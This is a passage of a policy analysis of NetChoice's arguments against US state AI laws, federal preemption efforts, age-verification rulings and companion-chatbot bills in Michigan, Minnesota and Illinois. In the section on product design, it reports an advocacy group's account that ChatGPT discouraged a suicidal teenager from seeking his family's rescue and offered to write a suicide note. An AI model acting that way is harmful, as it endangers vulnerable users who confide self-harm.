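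Colorado's own officials also wanted changes. Soon after the law passed, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez publicly promised to revise it. In May 2025, three months before DelBianco signed the letter, Weiser called the law "problematic" and recommended a one-year delay (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose their use of AI, because many were unprepared for impact assessments and his department would struggle to enforce them. His suggestion is close to what SB 26-189 requires of deployers.

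But Weiser thought developers other than start-ups should do the assessments, and that developers should have to test their products. SB 26-189 has no such duty. So Weiser, who would enforce the law, supported the lighter burden on deployers, but the bill requires less of developers than he proposed. The lighter burden on developers fits Oduro's account better. It is impossible to tell how much of this NetChoice achieved, because it was one of many groups lobbying and the state was also facing a federal lawsuit.

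### Washington's attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. Senators shortened the moratorium to five years, exempted general laws and tied it to federal broadband money. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a narrower version and abandoned it a day later. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Bos endorsed a moratorium in her filing ten weeks later.

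President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. NetChoice applauded the order, but EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said a president has no power to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

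The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. In an answer it proposed on 1 July 2026, the commission reasoned that if a state makes developers liable for discriminatory results, they may secretly alter accurate outputs, which could deceive consumers. Federal law might therefore preempt even Colorado's replacement act.

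In comments signed by Hedger, NetChoice (2026) told the FTC that its guidance "lacks the authority to bind" courts or companies, and that a business relying on it would have no defence against a state lawsuit. EPIC told the FTC the same day that the agency could not preempt state law. The two organisations want opposite outcomes, but they agree that only Congress can settle the matter, and Hedger asked the FTC to recommend a statute.

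On 4 June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years and set federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification. NetChoice called the draft "a great start" but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. A single rule would remove the patchwork of state laws, but NetChoice's members also care a great deal about what the rule requires.

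Four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a different plan. The White House was negotiating with Blackburn to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for supporting the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on deepfakes. The bargain is awkward for NetChoice, which wants preemption but opposes the online-safety laws that would come with it. Bos's filing left little room for accepting it, since she called age verification for lawful content "inappropriate at any level of government". She wanted no rule on that subject, not even a national one. The James Madison Institute, whose technology director signed the Colorado letter with DelBianco, urged the administration to "walk away". Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the talks were struggling by late June, partly because White House officials disagreed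 about how many state laws to override.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar new state duties on AI developers only in the areas the bill itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers and protect minors. Colorado's rules for employers would therefore probably survive, along with much of the overlap in Bos's hiring example.

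As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws, and Democrats will control the House from January. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. This would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would not give NetChoice what it wants, because companies would still have to track which state's law is strictest.

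### State law or no law

Critics reply that Congress has not yet faced a choice between fifty rules and one. The 2025 moratorium would have wiped out most state laws aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing", as Bullock (2025) writes in *AI Federalism*. He accepts that states could overregulate and that Congress sometimes preempts state rules to deregulate, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from controlling airlines' prices and routes while cutting federal controls too. But Congress knew that industry well by then, and it left most state aviation laws alone. Bullock wants Congress to decide what it will regulate and preempt state law only to that extent, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act works.

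A bare moratorium may also be unconstitutional. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate on a subject; it must also regulate the private companies involved. Bos did want national standards eventually, but her plan would have blocked state laws first, leaving the industry with less reason to accept a federal rule. Food manufacturers, for example, asked Congress for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s because they feared a confusing mix of state ones.

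NetChoice answers that a pause would not leave a legal gap. Bos wrote that it would keep "existing state and federal laws prohibiting bias and discrimination" in force for every technology, and the Senate's version did exempt general laws. This is a substantial answer for someone an employer rejects because of her race, but it doesn't address newer duties such as Colorado's human review, which general discrimination law doesn't normally require.

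Bos promised that the moratorium would spare existing law, but she also named New Jersey's guidance among the four most problematic AI measures in the country. That guidance explained how the state's existing discrimination law applies to automated tools, which is the approach NetChoice recommends elsewhere. If the moratorium spared existing law, New Jersey's rule would remain, and the employer in her example would still face different liability from state to state. Removing that difference would mean overriding laws she said a pause would leave in place.

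## Free-speech objections to age checks, children's safety laws and chatbot bills

Bos's third argument is that bills on children's online safety restrict what people of all ages can read and say, even when their sponsors present them as privacy or safety measures. This objection would apply equally to a national law, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. She developed the argument against age checks and design codes, and extended it to chatbot bills in 2026.

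### The case against Vermont's design code

In February 2025, a Vermont Senate committee was considering S.69, an age-appropriate design code. Such codes require companies to design services around children's interests if children are likely to use them. In *Vermont S. 69, an act relating to age-appropriate design code*, Bos (2025) opposed the bill on three grounds.

Bos argued that the bill would burden speech. It covered any service "reasonably likely to be accessed by minors", which she took to mean most of the internet, and it punished companies for harms too vague to predict. She said a company facing large fines would delete whole subjects to be safe, including material that helps teenagers. It would also have to check every user's age to know which users were children, and so collect identity documents or face scans that criminals could steal. She warned that "an unconstitutional law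 will protect zero children" and said courts had already blocked similar laws.

The objection about speech is the most persuasive. The New York Times filed a brief supporting NetChoice's suit against California's design code, so social media companies aren't the only ones worried. The objection about data is weaker. Bos said S.69 would have companies estimate ages with "reasonable" certainty, but she then warned of websites demanding passports, driver's licences and Social Security numbers. Verifying an age usually takes a document, while estimating it may take only data the company already has, such as what a user watches.

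NetChoice later made a complaint that is hard to reconcile with her warning. Paul Taske, the director of its Litigation Center, objected that the Vermont law would stop websites from "using information to remove underage accounts", according to *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026). If platforms can already find children's accounts this way, they can estimate ages without asking everyone for a passport. But estimates are sometimes wrong, and an adult mistaken for a child may still have to show identification.

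For court precedent, Bos relied on a 2023 ruling in which Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked California's code. She did not mention that the Ninth Circuit had set aside most of that order in August 2024. Freeman blocked the law again in March 2025, three weeks after Bos wrote, and Vermont's legislators tried to adjust S.69 to the new ruling, according to NetChoice's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). Governor Phil Scott signed the bill on 12 June 2025, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported. NetChoice sued on 24 November 2026 to stop the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

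### Rhode Island and the alternatives

Bos has made similar objections in Minnesota, Connecticut and Washington State. In Rhode Island in April 2026, she acknowledged that H 7632, another design code, "does not mandate age verification by its explicit terms". She argued that it would require age verification in practice, because its duties applied to "known children" and a company has to find out which users those are. But a company would owe these duties only to users it knows are children, so it would have little reason to check ages unless the bill treats companies as knowing what they should have found out.

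She also called the bill's definition of harm open-ended. It included reputational injury, "highly offensive" intrusions on a child's seclusion, and unfair or deceptive treatment. She predicted that platforms would respond by removing news coverage, religious views and discussions of mental health. Most of these terms come from privacy and consumer law, where judges have applied them for decades, and a rule against deceiving children seems unlikely to make a platform remove religious views. Reputational injury is the most likely to affect speech, since gossip about a classmate can cause it.

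Her case was stronger against a second bill before the same committee, HB 7953, which she described as banning all minors from social media accounts and requiring platforms to collect government identification. In *Rhode Island HB 7953, the Rhode Island Social Media Regulation Act*, Bos (2026) gave the example of a 16-year-old who finds support online for a chronic illness. The ban would apply to that teenager even if the parents approved of the account. The privacy objection to this bill doesn't depend on speculation about how companies would respond, and rules on deleting the data can't prevent a breach that happens before the data is deleted.

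Instead of design codes, Bos proposed that states teach digital literacy, extend child abuse laws to AI-generated images, and give police more money to investigate abuse. A state could do all of this and still regulate autoplay or night-time notifications, so her proposals would add to a design code more than replace it. Many states have already acted on AI-generated images. Her claim that police investigate fewer than 1% of child abuse reports would strongly support more funding, but she gave no source for it in either state. The paragraph on digital literacy in her Vermont letter is partly about spotting "deceptive statements regarding elections", which is unrelated to design codes.

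### What the courts have decided

Bos told Rhode Island's legislators that "laws structured like H 7632 do not survive First Amendment scrutiny" and called the pattern "consistent and unmistakable". NetChoice has often won in trial courts, but since September 2025 several appeal courts have sided mostly with the states.

| Date | Law | Decision | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Aug 2023 | Arkansas: age checks and parental consent for social media | Trial judge blocks it | NetChoice |
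| 18 Sept 2023 | California: design code | Trial judge blocks it, and again in March 2025 after a partial reversal | NetChoice |
| 12 Feb 2024 | Ohio: parental consent for under-16s | Trial judge blocks it | NetChoice |
| 27 June 2025 | Texas: age checks on pornography sites | Supreme Court upholds it | State |
| 9 Sept 2025 | California: addictive feeds | Ninth Circuit blocks only the rule on hiding "like" counts | Mostly state |
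| 24 Nov 2025 | Maryland: design code | Trial judge lets the suit proceed but leaves the law in force | Mixed |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Virginia: one hour of social media a day for under-16s without parental consent | Trial judge blocks it | NetChoice |
| June 2026 | Ohio: the same law as in 2024 | Sixth Circuit lifts the block | State |
| 14 Oct 2026 | Florida HB 3: no accounts under 14, parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit lets the state enforce it | State |
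| 15 Oct 2026 | Georgia: age checks and parental consent for under-16s | Eleventh Circuit rejects NetChoice's challenge | State |

A trade group for the pornography industry, not NetChoice, brought the Texas case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny. States may keep pornography from minors, so the reasoning does not automatically extend to social media, where most posts are lawful for teenagers to read. But the decision means that age checks are not unconstitutional in themselves. Bos wrote the following April that the Supreme Court had "repeatedly struck down" the infrastructure for identifying users' ages, and did not mention that it had upheld one such law. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis, who oppose these laws, see the Ohio ruling as evidence that judges are now accepting age checks well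 beyond pornography.

The Florida ruling is the most damaging defeat for Bos's argument because the judges reached the constitutional question. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that they reversed the injunction and that all three agreed the law passes intermediate scrutiny. The law, HB 3, covers only platforms that have features such as infinite scrolling and that many under-16s use for two hours or more a day, so it is narrower than a design code covering most of the internet. Other states can copy it.

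The Georgia ruling settled less, and NetChoice could try again with better evidence. It had attacked the whole law without showing the full range of services the law covered, and had not even listed all its own affected members, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The Supreme Court threw out both appeal rulings in *Moody*, one in favour of each side, because of the same gap in evidence. NetChoice's challenge to California's rule on personalised feeds also failed, because it lacked standing, the legal right to bring that claim for its members. An individual company might do better.

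NetChoice's best recent result came in its challenge to Virginia's limits on social media time. The trial judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting children but found the law poorly tailored to that interest, partly because it exempted video games, which can also be addictive. In August a divided Fourth Circuit panel refused to let Virginia enforce the law during its appeal, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reports. At the hearing on 28 October, one judge complained of a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

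Bos's lists of blocked laws have quickly gone out of date. In March 2026 she named Ohio among the states whose laws courts had blocked. That was true until June, when a divided panel revived the law, according to Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*. When NetChoice sued Vermont in November, it still counted Arkansas and Louisiana among its successes, along with California, Texas and Utah, but not Ohio. Her footnote to the Rhode Island testimony described the South Carolina case as "preliminary injunction; active litigation", but Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026) reports that no court had entered an injunction there by June. Bos is reliable when she predicts a lawsuit, but much less so when she predicts who will win it.

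### Michigan: a chatbot as a book or newspaper

Michigan's SB 760 would bar companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm their safety, wellbeing or development, according to the legislation tracker Ungovr. Companies could be fined up to $25,000 per violation, and minors or their guardians could sue (LegiPlex, 2025). The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025) wrote that it originally developed the measure in California. Governor Newsom vetoed the California version in October 2025 because he feared it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

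In testimony on 4 March 2026 (NetChoice, 2026), Bos argued that a chatbot is "not meaningfully different" from books, films, newspapers or websites as a way of conveying ideas. She wrote that the Supreme Court "has made clear" that people have a right to receive lawful information, including information generated by AI. The Court has recognised a right to receive information but has not decided how it applies to AI output.

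The best support for her comparison is a 2011 case she quoted, in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed." The Court protected games even though they are interactive. But unlike newspapers, the products SB 760 is about remember what a lonely user told them last week and ask how she is feeling.

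Bos objected that the definition of a companion chatbot would also cover tutoring and wellness apps. By her summary, the definition requires a chatbot to retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. A tutoring app that only tracks a pupil's progress would not meet it. A wellness app might well do so, but the bill would keep the app from minors only if harm were foreseeable.

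Her objection to the knowledge standard is more serious. From January 2027, a company could be liable even if it did not know that a user was a minor. Bos called this "strict liability" and said it would force companies to verify ages. "Strict liability" is too strong a term because harm would still have to be foreseeable. According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill as introduced, companies would not have to verify ages. They could instead make their chatbots safe enough for children or remove the riskiest features for everybody.

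That second option raises a stronger free-speech objection than the one Bos made, because it would limit adults to what is suitable for children. The Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law restricting books for that reason in 1957.

Bos also objected to private lawsuits, especially because the bill allowed punitive damages and left terms such as "optimizing engagement" unclear. Her worry about vague terms is fair, but without private suits an injured child would depend on the state to act. The Senate passed an amended version 20–17 on 29 April, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 Senate Bill 760* (2025), and sent it to a House committee, where it was still pending in mid-2026.

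### Minnesota: professional advice and a 72-hour lockout

Seven weeks after her Michigan testimony, Bos opposed Minnesota's SF 4997 in a letter published by NetChoice (2026). Readers can check most of her description of the bill against the House bill with the same title, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4452* (2026). However, a Senate committee amended SF 4997 on the day of her letter, so the two bills' wording may now differ.

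Bos first objected to a ban on chatbots giving "substantive" advice that a human would need a professional licence to give. The House bill limits the ban to medical, mental health and legal matters. She complained that it had no clear limit and threatened general health information and explanations of the law. Licensing law does supply a limit, because nobody needs a licence to explain what a tenancy agreement is. But a company would struggle to apply that limit across millions of conversations in which users ask about their own symptoms and landlords. Under the bill, a company also cannot escape liability just by telling users they are talking to a machine. Bos was right that a warning would restrict less speech than a ban, which matters under strict scrutiny.

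She was less accurate about liability, writing that companies would be responsible for "outcomes they cannot reasonably predict or prevent". Under the House bill, a company is strictly liable for a minor's self-harm resulting from its companion chatbot only if it failed to make a "prudent and good faith effort" to identify minors and find weaknesses in its system. The rule is still harsh on careless companies, which would be liable even if better age checks would not have prevented the injury.

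Bos also claimed that customer service tools and productivity assistants would face the same liability as companion chatbots. The House bill's advice ban and its duty to tell users that they are talking to AI would cover those tools, but its self-harm rules apply only to chatbots whose "primary function" is to simulate a relationship.

Those rules require companies to detect users' thoughts of self-harm. Bos called this surveillance that might deter vulnerable people from seeking help. A chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so the added privacy risk depends mostly on what the company records and who sees it. The House bill limits neither, and legislators could add limits without dropping the detection requirement.

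Her best objection is to the House bill's lockout. Once a company finds that a user is expressing thoughts of self-harm, it must show a crisis contact and shut the user out for at least 72 hours, even if the chatbot did nothing wrong. Bos argued that this could cut off something that comforts or calms the person. A user who knows about the lockout may also hide such thoughts to avoid it. Connecticut's SB 5 requires a referral to crisis services but no lockout. The House bill applies the lockout to a "covered user" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether adults are included.

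The Senate committee laid SF 4997 over on 24 April, putting off a decision, and FastDemocracy's *SF 4997* (2026) lists no later action.

### Illinois and the problem of knowing a user's age

On 27 May Bos opposed Illinois SB 316, a bill on AI companions, in testimony published by NetChoice (2026). She described the bill as covering systems designed to simulate "ongoing human-like relationships", but warned that it would also cover business software that learns a user's preferences. That description would exclude most such software, since a program that remembers how a user likes reports laid out isn't simulating a relationship.

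She then objected that the bill would treat a company as knowing a user's age if any information it held, including a marketing inference, showed that the user was a minor. She thought this would push companies to collect more data. It could just as easily push them to collect less, because a company with less data has less information that could show a user is a minor.

By this point Bos had made nearly the same objection to every way of deciding when a company owes duties to a child. Each time, she predicted intrusive age checks. The Rhode Island bill covered children the company knew about, and the Illinois bill covered those its data revealed. The Minnesota bill required the company to make a reasonable effort to find out, and the Michigan bill applied regardless of what the company knew. Any rule that treats children differently creates some pressure to identify them. But if that were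 enough reason to reject a bill, it would also count against the federal children's privacy law, which Bos cited in Vermont as a reason for the state not to act.

Bos used her strongest language against a clause preserving people's existing right to sue over defective products, writing that it would make developing AI systems in Illinois "economically impossible." But the clause would create no new liability. NetChoice had argued in Connecticut that existing law made new AI rules unnecessary, and if that is right, an injured user in Illinois should be able to rely on existing law.

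### Product design or speech

Supporters of these bills point to reported deaths. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited several high-profile incidents in which chatbot users harmed or killed themselves. The Minnesota Family Council's *Outlaws Chatbot Companies from Having Minor Users* (2026), a campaign page on a related bill, describes a teenager who told ChatGPT that he wanted his family to be able to rescue him from a suicide attempt. According to the group, ChatGPT discouraged this and offered to write a suicide note. Such cases explain why legislators want to act, but they can't show how often chatbots cause harm or how many people chatbots help.

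Supporters answer the constitutional objection by arguing that the laws regulate products, not speech. In defending an earlier Vermont bill, Irwin (2024) argued that a design code governs how companies use children's data and features such as autoplay, whatever the content. EPIC makes the same case in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits* (2026) and accuses NetChoice of "repeating the same losing arguments". EPIC is overconfident, given the Virginia injunction, but the distinction between products and speech works well for features like autoplay, which a company can switch off without removing any video.

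The distinction is harder to draw for chatbots, because much of their design consists of words. *Model State Law*, a template for state bills from the consumer group Public Citizen, restricts chatbots that claim to have emotions, present themselves as a friend or romantic partner, or nudge users to return for emotional support. A limit on nudges resembles a limit on notifications, but a judge could well treat a ban on claiming to be sad as content-based, because it restricts what the chatbot may say.

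An early ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, divided the question in a similar way. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

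Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Bos's comparison with books relies on the same right, which doesn't require a chatbot to have rights. This argument would help NetChoice most against Minnesota's advice ban, which keeps adults from getting answers they ask for. It would help much less against a limit on nudges, since users haven't asked for those.
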